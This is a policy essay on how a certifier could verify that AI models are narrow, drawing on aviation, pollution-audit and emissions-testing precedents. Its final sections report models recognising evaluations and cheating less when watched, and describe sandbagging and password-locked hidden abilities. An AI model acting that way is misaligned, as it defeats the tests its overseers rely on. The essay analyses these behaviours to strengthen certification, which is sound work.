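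Boeing separated the management of its unit from its design engineers in 2021 and appointed an ombudsperson for unit members in 2022. The law also required an outside review, for which an expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and conducted over 250 interviews. In 2024 the panel concluded that the reorganization had reduced but not removed opportunities for interference and retaliation. Boeing could still punish unit members through their salaries or layoff rankings. Some members had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of how well the reforms were working, but Boeing provided none.

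DOT OIG made 14 recommendations in its 2021 audit, and its summary lists two as open. One is to update the changed product rule, which sets out when a modified design may still follow older rules.

The FAA also took back one of Boeing's delegated powers, the right to issue airworthiness certificates for newly built aircraft. It did so for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, citing production problems with the 787. Issuing the certificate is a final check that a particular aircraft is fit for delivery, whereas MCAS was a design problem. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), published that October, concluded that those processes were not effective.

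The FAA began to return the power to issue airworthiness certificates to Boeing in September 2025, when FAA and Boeing inspectors started issuing them in alternate weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the two groups reached similar findings. Since July 20, 2026, the FAA has allowed Boeing to issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. FAA inspectors remain in the factories, where they are supposed to concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

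The alternating weeks were a sensible way to test a delegate, because the FAA could compare Boeing's results with its own. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the agency was deciding whether to trust it, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how Boeing will behave in five years, under pressure to deliver aircraft faster.

### Which parts of a narrowness test to delegate

An AI certifier would have many of the same reasons to delegate. The developer's staff know the model best, having worked with it for months. The developer also has the chips and software to run the model, which might take an outsider weeks to set up. The certifier would need some help from the staff whether or not it trusted the company.

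Limited computing power is a weaker reason to delegate testing to the developer for narrow models than for frontier ones. A fine-tuning test on a protein model might cost only a few hundred dollars, so a certifier could afford to repeat it. Skilled people would probably be scarcer than computing power, especially if hundreds of hospitals and laboratories applied for certification at once.

The developer's staff could reasonably run the tests if the certifier specifies the questions, software tools, amount of fine-tuning and scoring method in advance. The staff would submit complete logs and the hash of the weights, and the certifier would repeat a secret sample of the tests, as *Certified Safe* proposes for frontier models.

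The instructions would have to specify the testers' effort as well as the procedure. A clumsy prompt or a poorly chosen learning rate could help a model pass by lowering its scores outside its field, without anyone falsifying a result. Manufacturers can influence even government tests. A staff report for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran those tests while deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

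The certifier should decide for itself what kind of model it is certifying. In 2013, Boeing's employees chose to describe MCAS as an addition to an old system, which affected how closely the FAA examined it. A developer could likewise describe a model that reads written instructions as a protein predictor with a convenient search box. The developer's test results might all be accurate, but it would have run too few tests.

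The developer also should not decide whether a change is important enough to report. Boeing expanded MCAS to solve a handling problem it needed to fix, and the people who approved the change were also responsible for delivering the aircraft. An AI developer that adds text to a protein model's training data might have an equally good technical reason. The certifier should receive a record of every update, including those the developer considers trivial, and decide which ones need a new assessment. That would be a lot of paperwork, but software could flag the unusual cases.

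If a developer has its own testers, they should be able to contact the certifier without going through a manager. Their pay and jobs also need protection, since Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and layoffs after its reorganization. A large AI company could set up a separate unit with these protections, but in a university laboratory with six researchers, the people testing the model would be the ones who had trained it, so the certifier would have to send someone else.

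## Making testers independent of firms and of states

Testers from outside a company may still depend on it for their fees and their next contract. The best evidence on how much this distorts their reports, and how to correct it, comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Under a system that Gujarat's High Court set up in 1996, heavily polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires its own auditor, who should visit three times a year to measure its water and air pollution. As safeguards, the state regulator certified auditors and could decertify them for false reports, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors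 were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to submit this kind of audit in two industrial regions. They moved about half of the plants, chosen at random, to a new system for 2009 and 2010:

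1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

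Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee in rupees | About 24,000 | 45,000 |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

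Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, while re-checks found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better firms joining it.

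Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system, although the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was slightly over. Similarly, honest testing of AI models would do little good if the certifier rarely refused a certificate.

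The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. Two years may also be too short for auditors to start colluding with the colleges that check them.

A narrowness certifier could look for the same clustering. If the highest permitted score on a coding test were 5%, and the models one evaluator tested kept scoring 4.8%, the certifier would have good reason to repeat that evaluator's tests.

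### Competition among vehicle testers

Competition between testers can make the problem worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State. Most of the testers were private garages that also did repairs, so a driver who got an easy pass might come back as a customer. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate. Since only about 7% of cars failed, that rise means roughly one in a hundred cars that should have failed got through.

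This study was observational, and cars may be in better condition in districts with many garages. But Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's model, age and mileage, and three other findings also suggest leniency. The pass rate did not rise with the number of neighbours at facilities that tested only their own organisation's fleet and had no customers to lose, or for cars from 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to manipulate. New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

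The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't offer drivers a discount and seem to have offered leniency instead. A standard fee for AI evaluations would have the same weakness if developers could still choose their evaluator. The finding about new garages is also a reason for caution if a government wants to shorten a queue by licensing many new evaluators at once.

### The remedies and their costs

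Assigning evaluators by lot removes their reason to build a reputation for leniency. It is cheap to run, but it needs a pool of evaluators who can do the same job. Any qualified auditor can sample a textile plant's wastewater, but someone who can test a driving model may be a poor judge of a protein model. If the certifier holds a separate draw for each speciality, each draw may include only two or three evaluators, and a developer could cultivate all of them. A developer that withdraws an application and reapplies should get the same evaluator, because otherwise it could keep reapplying until it drew one it liked.

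With pooled fees, developers pay into a fund and the certifier pays the evaluators from it. The certifier then has to set the price, and if it is too low, the tests will be superficial. Fees would have to rise with the size of the model, and university laboratories might need a subsidy. A flat fee also rewards evaluators for doing as little as possible, so someone has to check their work.

Re-testing a sample does this, but it works best on evaluators with many clients. If the certifier repeats 20% of the evaluations, an evaluator who falsifies ten of them has a chance of

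0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

of escaping every check. One who falsifies only three has a 51% chance. This matters for frontier models, because there are so few developers that an evaluator may have only two or three clients, and the certifier would have to repeat most of the work. Narrow models are easier in this respect, because there would be far more applicants.

Measuring a chimney's emissions a second time gives roughly the right answer, but a second evaluator of an AI model may miss the same ability as the first. The certifier could therefore base accuracy bonuses partly on whether evaluators find abilities that it has itself hidden in models. It could also pay the second evaluator extra for finding something that the first one missed.

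Liability would make an evaluator pay for a careless certificate, as French courts eventually made TÜV Rheinland do over the PIP breast implants. It would cost the government little at first, but evaluators would need insurance, which they might not be able to get, and some would leave the market. Evaluators who could be sued for a wrong pass but not for a wrong failure would also tend to fail doubtful models. During a halt, a wrong failure is safer than a wrong pass, but a hospital whose harmless scan reader was failed would lose the use of it.

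Rotating auditors has a weaker record. Gujarat's three-year limit was already in force when auditors were falsifying more than a quarter of their readings, perhaps because a plant could replace one lenient firm with another. Each change also loses what the old auditor had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to get to know a client, as in financial auditing. An AI evaluator might reasonably keep the same developer for three years, after which the certifier would draw a new name.

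Public testers don't need clients, but the government would have to pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff. Salaried officials can also come under pressure, as the FAA's own specialists did when their managers overruled them in Boeing's favor. And a government that wants its AI industry to succeed has an interest in the test results.

These remedies work better together. Duflo and colleagues point out that re-checks alone give weak incentives while plants still choose their auditors, and that if nobody checked the readings, an auditor could pocket higher pay or share it with the client. A certifier that uses private evaluators should therefore adopt at least the lottery, the pooled fee and the re-tests. The researchers tentatively estimate that the whole reform in Gujarat cost $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and produced benefits of $7,300.

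### What Washington is offering AI evaluators

Few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and they usually need the developer's permission. Testers can depend on developers even when they aren't paid by them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has relied on them for access and free computing credits. A developer that disliked its findings could offer less of both next time.

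The American proposals of 2026 concern the safety of the most capable models, and none would have evaluators certify that a model is narrow. They are still the best indication of the kind of evaluator that a body certifying narrowness could hire.

Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by December 31. The promises are voluntary, and no deadline applies to the auditors' work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company will choose its own auditor, as firms did under Gujarat's old system, but this arrangement has no certification and no legal duty to submit a report. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had warned Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech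 companies will allow them to" and asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on private "independent verification organizations". Under the July version, which Trahan has since revised, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee these organizations and have 180 days to write the licensing rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). That version would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the developers, according to the LessWrong forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

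An earlier draft, summarised in the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, would have required developers to hire a licensed verifier and let the government revoke the licence of any verifier that wasn't independent. But it would also have protected verifiers from claims for losses, which would have removed liability as a check on them.

Licensing is useful because it gives evaluators something to lose. But Gujarat's auditors were in effect licensed, and the threat of losing certification did not keep them honest while plants chose and paid them. The yearly report would be more informative if it included repeat tests, since a review of contracts and ownership can miss a lenient evaluator.

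Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The draft would not even require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Open entry might bring in good evaluators faster, because a licensing office can be slow. But it would leave the government with no easy way to remove a bad evaluator, and the New York garages suggest that newcomers would feel the most pressure to please clients.

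The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider it the strongest of three current bills but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to start (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The sponsors were still asking for advice on the text when they released an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

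Government evaluators on site would have secure salaries and wouldn't need a developer's goodwill to get access. But they might come to sympathise with the people they work beside, and some researchers on auditing think such closeness makes impartiality psychologically impossible. The Gujarat results are mildly encouraging here, since the same audit firms reported differently once their incentives changed. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would also help.

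The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework that would have to build a market of private assessors from scratch. It points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. This argument is convincing for frontier models but less so for narrow ones, because a government can't place a permanent evaluator in every hospital that trains a scan reader. A narrowness certifier would probably need private evaluators for routine applications and its own staff for the largest models and the re-tests. The law should require applicants to give both groups the access they need, including permission to fine-tune the model.

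### When a state wants its own models to pass

Assigning evaluators by lottery and paying them from a pooled fee can make them independent of developers, but neither measure addresses a government that wants its own country's developers to succeed. Under an international halt, a country that certified a broad model as narrow would gain a capable system that its rivals had agreed not to build. Its officials might be able to do this without lying, by appointing evaluators who aren't thorough.

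Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, obliges each member to recognise another's certificates of airworthiness if the requirements behind them meet international minimum standards. These certificates cover individual aircraft, and authorities still decide for themselves whether to approve a foreign design. Bilateral agreements make that approval easier. Under the agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, each side accepts much of the other's work on a new design and concentrates its own review on novel features and differences between the two sets of rules.

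A country has good reasons to certify its aircraft honestly. Its own citizens fly in them, crashes are hard to hide, and foreign airlines will stop buying from a manufacturer whose certificates they distrust. It has much less reason to certify AI models honestly. It would get most of the benefit of a broad model certified as narrow, while any catastrophe would affect everyone, and other countries might never find out that the certificate was false.

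Even in aviation, other regulators lost trust in the FAA over the Boeing 737 MAX. European regulators had accepted the design in 2017, relying heavily on the FAA's work. After the second crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day and the EU did so the day after, both before the FAA. The EU, Canada and China then each reviewed Boeing's changes themselves instead of accepting the FAA's November 2020 approval. Canada and the EU let the MAX return in January 2021 with some conditions of their own. For example, they allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA did not.

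Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA's decision. The pandemic had reduced the need for aircraft, and relations with Washington were poor, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to safety concerns. A country that does its own review can catch another country's mistakes, but it can also use the review to delay a rival's product without giving the real reason.

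Recognition can also end for reasons unrelated to testing. For years, the EU and Switzerland accepted each other's assessments of medical devices under a mutual agreement. When the EU's stricter device law began to apply in May 2021, the EU declined to update the agreement because the two sides had failed to settle a broader treaty on their relations. Swiss makers then needed a representative and an importer in the EU, and the EU stopped accepting certificates from Switzerland's notified body. Switzerland kept accepting certificates from EU notified bodies because its hospitals needed the devices.

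A treaty on AI should therefore specify what happens to existing certificates if recognition ends. A Swiss manufacturer could relabel its products and appoint a representative, but nobody can undo the training of a model whose certificate has lapsed. The safest rule might be to keep such a model on approved servers and bar its developer from training it further until another country's evaluators have tested it.

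### Two inspectors and two vetoes

Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors from both the United States and China must approve every training run in the monitored band, so neither country has to trust the other's certificates. The two governments are also the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties don't trust each other, so the treaty also supports each country's own efforts to gather information. They keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, but would let other powerful states join.

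Requiring two approvals makes a false certificate less likely and a wrongful refusal more likely. Suppose each inspector would wrongly pass a broad model 20% of the time and wrongly reject a narrow one 10% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would pass a broad model in only

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of cases, but at least one would reject a narrow model in

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

of cases. The real improvement would be smaller, since two inspectors who run the same tests will often miss the same ability. The treaty could reduce this problem by having each country write its own tests and keep the questions secret from the other.

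The calculation also assumes that both inspectors are trying to get the right answer. China could reject an American drug-design model because a Chinese company is developing a competitor, or because of a dispute over tariffs. The two countries could also trade approvals, each accepting the other's doubtful models in return for approval of its own. Other countries would have no inspector to object.

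A third inspector, drawn by lot from other member countries, would make such deals riskier. The treaty could also require each refusal to include a written reason and the supporting test result, and let a panel from several countries overrule any refusal made without evidence. The United States and China would probably resist giving up a veto. They might accept the panel for narrow models first, since less is at stake with a model that reads medical scans than with a language model.

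Delay would be a serious problem because the monitored band starts so low that many university laboratories would need approval from both Washington and Beijing. If a project were refused whenever an inspector failed to respond, either country could block it by doing nothing. But if no response meant approval, a country could flood the other with applications in the hope that some went unread. Sending the case to the third inspector after a deadline would avoid both problems, but it would require more staff.

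Inspection also gives each country a chance to spy on the other. The inspectors would see training code and data and, at first, have continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information, but think the risk is worth taking to prevent superintelligence. For a narrow model, the most valuable secret is often the data. A drug company might have spent years measuring how its compounds behave, and a hospital's patients never agreed to show their scans to a foreign government.

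*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how countries might evaluate each other's models without exposing such secrets. The evaluators must be sure they have the right model, both sides must be able to protect their information, and the tests must work. One possible tool is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. It could also confirm that the weights being tested are the ones the developer trained or deployed.

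The technology would suit narrowness tests well, because the evaluators mainly need the scores. The inspecting country could run its secret questions on the developer's secret weights, and only the results would leave the chip. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state, which is the kind of attack that tests under a treaty would have to resist.

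Until better chips exist, testing would have to rely largely on physical access. The two countries could build a shared data centre, bring the model there on a sealed drive, and let inspectors from both sides watch the tests and destroy the drive afterwards. This would be slow and expensive for hundreds of small models, but more practical for the few that are large enough to need an exemption from the ban, and whose theft or false certification would matter most.

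## Showing that a capability is absent

Under the medical device, aviation and EU notified-body regimes, testers mostly check whether a product does what it should, such as detecting a disease or climbing steeply enough after takeoff, and a good demonstration can largely show that it does. A narrowness certificate would instead state that there are many things a model can't do. If an honest, independent tester asks the model for a computer program and gets nonsense, the model may be unable to program, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way.

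The best precedent for certifying an absence comes from aviation, whose software standard makes engineers search for functions that nobody asked for.

### Unintended functions in airborne software

DO-178C is the main standard aviation authorities use to approve aircraft software. RTCA, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart completed it in 2011. The standard requires evidence that the software meets its requirements, and confidence "in the absence of unintended functionality".

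Engineers trace every line of code back to a requirement, and every requirement forward to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A line that serves no requirement shouldn't be there. Engineers also record which parts of the code run during the tests.

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) explains why the recording is necessary. The tutorial covers the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, but DO-178C kept most of its text. Engineers write the tests from the requirements. If a programmer has left in a maintenance routine that no requirement mentions, no test will be written to run it, but the recording will show that it never ran. The engineers must then add a missing test or requirement, remove the routine, or show that it can't run in flight.

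The amount of checking depends on the software's assurance level, which follows from the worst effect that a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition's own effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
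| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No such rule |
| E | None | 0 | No such rule |

A statement is a single instruction, and a decision is a point where the program chooses what to do. The level A rule, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the other conditions stay the same.

Take an airliner's ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings after landing to press the aircraft onto its wheels. Suppose the software raises them if the pilot has armed them and either there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning. Four tests are enough:

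| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the arming, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight on the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the spinning. In each pair, the outcome changes. A decision with n inputs generally needs at least n + 1 such tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 20 inputs, that is at least 21 tests instead of about a million.

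Some mistakes can still pass these tests. If the code raised the spoilers when exactly one of the two wheel signals was present, all four tests would pass, yet the spoilers would stay down in an ordinary landing, when both signals are present. Engineers would almost certainly catch this mistake because they would also test an ordinary landing. The official explanation of the standard, which Hayhurst and colleagues quote, claims only "a greater level of confidence" that the software has no unintended functions.

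The standard's safety record is nonetheless very good. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that there is no recorded commercial crash due to a failure in software certified under it. The two 737 MAX crashes are consistent with that statement only because MCAS did what Boeing had specified. Certification under the standard checks code against requirements, but can't show that the requirements are right.

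### Why learned weights defeat the method

The code that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies the input by the weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats. One photograph of a mole might run nearly every line of a melanoma classifier, so a single test would come close to full statement coverage. Engineers could also trace each line to a requirement such as "multiply these two tables of numbers". Neither the coverage nor the tracing would show what the classifier can do, because its abilities are in the weights.

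Training adjusts a model's weights together to reduce its errors, so engineers don't choose individual weights to meet requirements. A single weight can contribute to many outputs, and in most designs nearly every weight is used in every calculation. Looking for parts of the network that the tests never used would therefore not reveal a hidden ability.

DO-178C covers data files that change how a program behaves without changing its code, such as a configuration table. Developers must verify the file together with the program, or test the program over the whole range of values the file could contain. A neural network's weights resemble a configuration table with millions or billions of entries. A developer can test the network with one set of weights, but measuring code coverage won't show whether the tests were thorough.

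Valentin (2022) points out in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* that conventional certification often analyses every path through a program, which is infeasible for a network with millions of unstructured intermediate values. Even a small network of 300 units that can each be on or off has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to list.

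Mathematical proof can sometimes replace listing. Researchers have proved safety properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks with about 300 units. But Levy and Perl put the practical limit of such methods at a few thousand units, far below the size of the models that would need an exemption. A proof also needs an exact statement. Researchers can write "never advise a left turn when the other aircraft is close on the left" as a formula, but nobody knows how to write "cannot program a computer" as a condition on a network's outputs.

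### What aviation does with machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, the agency released a draft of the last concept paper in its current plan. EASA says the draft extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In September, EASA (2026) still described the specifications as a proposal.

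The main idea is learning assurance, which means collecting evidence about the data and the training as well as the finished model. EASA's reason is that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Engineers often draw ordinary software development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA's version is a W, with added stages for preparing the data, training the model and verifying what it learned.

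The developer has to define the conditions in which the system will operate, such as runway types and weather, and show that it performs reliably in all of them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have fitted machine learning into the conventional process up to level C for a few uses, including software that recognises runway signs. The usual methods aren't enough for more critical systems.

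This evidence is about whether the model does its job. EASA suggests that regulators ask what a system should not be used for, but the answer only limits the system's use and doesn't establish what else it can do. This is acceptable in aviation because a system on an aircraft acts only through its connections, so any unrelated capability in a runway detector would not reach the pilots.

American researchers are trying a different approach called Overarching Properties, which replaces a long list of objectives with three: intent, correctness and innocuity. Innocuity means that any behaviour beyond what the designers intended is safe. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the approach to a machine-learning system at level A. Someone certifying that a model is narrow might similarly ask whether its extra abilities are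 harmless instead of whether it has any. Engineers can answer that question for an aircraft by working out what the worst possible output would do to the controls, but the effect of the worst output from a model that anyone can download depends on what people connect it to.

Aviation can also limit a network while it runs. Future collision-avoidance systems will choose their advice from tables that take up hundreds of gigabytes, but Christensen and colleagues cite a current flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the tables but makes mistakes. The researchers ran every entry of two simplified tables through networks and recorded the errors in a small correction table, which the system checks before using the network's answer. In the best designs, the network alone got at least 97% of the entries right, and with the correction table the system got them all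 right.

The guarantee covers only the points in the table, and it depends on a complete list of correct answers, which someone certifying that a model is narrow doesn't have. But the horizontal version of the system can give only five pieces of advice (a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn), so it can't produce a sentence, whatever the network has learned.

### Three thousand failures in a row

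Suppose a certifier gives a protein model 3,000 programming problems and it solves none. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

With 3,000 trials, the success rate is therefore at most about 0.1%.

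Aviation authorities require far lower failure rates. Levy and Perl give the limit for a critical function such as flight control as one failure in 10⁹ hours. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. This is one reason authorities rely heavily on how engineers designed and checked the software.

Even a 0.1% success rate may be too high for a narrowness certificate. If attempts are independent, 3,000 of them give about a 95% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts are easy to discard when a computer can check the answers, as it often can with programs.

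The larger problem is that the formula requires a random sample from everything the certificate covers. Nobody has a list of all the tasks outside protein science, so the certifier would draw its problems from a test bank, and the result would apply only to problems like those in the bank. If the certifier divided the 3,000 trials equally among 30 subjects, the limit would be 3% for each of those subjects, and there would be no limit for any other subject.

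A developer who wanted to hide an ability could exploit this. Suppose a model writes code only when given a password of eight lower-case letters. There are about 2 × 10¹¹ such passwords, so 3,000 random guesses would have roughly one chance in 70 million of finding it. The certifier could correctly report a success rate below 0.1%, even though anyone with the password could get code every time.

The trials also share a prompting method. In 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a language model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Thousands of earlier trials without those words would have given a precise but misleading estimate of what the model could do. For judging whether a different prompt would reveal a capability, 3,000 trials with one method are closer to one trial than to 3,000.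 Fine-tuning can change the result even more, as it did when it easily restored filtered abilities.

Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate that avoids some of these problems by aiming for less. A public authority would first set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. A testing method called RoMA would then estimate the failure rate by making small random changes to inputs and seeing how the model responds, without looking inside it. On collision-avoidance networks small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true figures and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

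Such a certificate could work for a model that reads medical scans on a controlled server, because the certifier could sample the scans hospitals send. It wouldn't work for a downloadable model, because the method treats failures as random and excludes deliberate attacks, and people who want to broaden a model will search for inputs that make it do more.

The 3/n rule is more useful for testing evaluators. If a government planted hidden abilities in 30 models and an evaluator found every one, the evaluator's miss rate on models like these would be at most about 10%.

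### Products that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected emissions tests. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while the steering wheel stays still. The software detected the test from signs such as steering, speed and air pressure, and then ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

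Outsiders who weren't looking for fraud caught Volkswagen. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on the road with portable equipment, expecting American models to do well. In 2014 the researchers reported that two Volkswagens had emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit. Regulators then pressed the company for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after they had refused to approve its 2016 models.

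The EU had already banned such software, so it changed how authorities look for it. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test, although the road limit for nitrogen oxides was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Manufacturers must also tell the approval authority about any software strategy that alters emissions control in particular conditions. Under a law in force since September 2020, EU countries must check cars already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year. The Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

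An AI certifier could copy all three measures. It could test models through ordinary customer accounts, require developers to declare anything that makes a model respond differently in different settings, and keep testing after release. But a road test works because a dirty engine pollutes on every trip. The same approach could miss a capability locked behind a password, because the model behaves the same in ordinary use as in the test until someone enters the password.

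Volkswagen's engineers had to program their software to detect emissions tests, but some AI models now recognise tests without anyone having programmed them to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure also appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

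A model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, but there is some evidence that recent models do change theirs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the LessWrong forum, the researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison.

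Anthropic has looked inside its models for the same effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found internal signs that awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for an older model, Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

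These findings are about how models behave, while a narrowness test measures what they can do. A model would have to fail on purpose to defeat such a test, and none of the three findings shows a model doing that. A general model could have a reason to fail, though, if it inferred that a low programming score would keep it in use. Fine-tuning on correct answers is a partial safeguard because it can bring out an ability that prompting alone doesn't reveal.

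Supporters of an exemption reasonably reply that most narrow models have little scope for any of this. A protein predictor takes strings of amino acids as input. Its training data presumably included nothing about regulators or certificates, it has no goals that a certificate would serve, and it can't interpret instructions in English. The reply relies only on the claim that the model has no language and doesn't act on its own, which is weaker than assuming that the model is narrow, so the argument isn't circular. A certifier can check much of that claim from the training data and the design before testing anything else.

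The reply doesn't cover cheating by the developer. Volkswagen's software had no understanding of regulators either, and a developer could train a protein model to respond to a particular sequence as a password. The reply also fails for some models that people would like to exempt. For example, researchers have built driving models on top of language models, and these driving models may contain a good deal of information about tests.

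### Narrow models under a general agent

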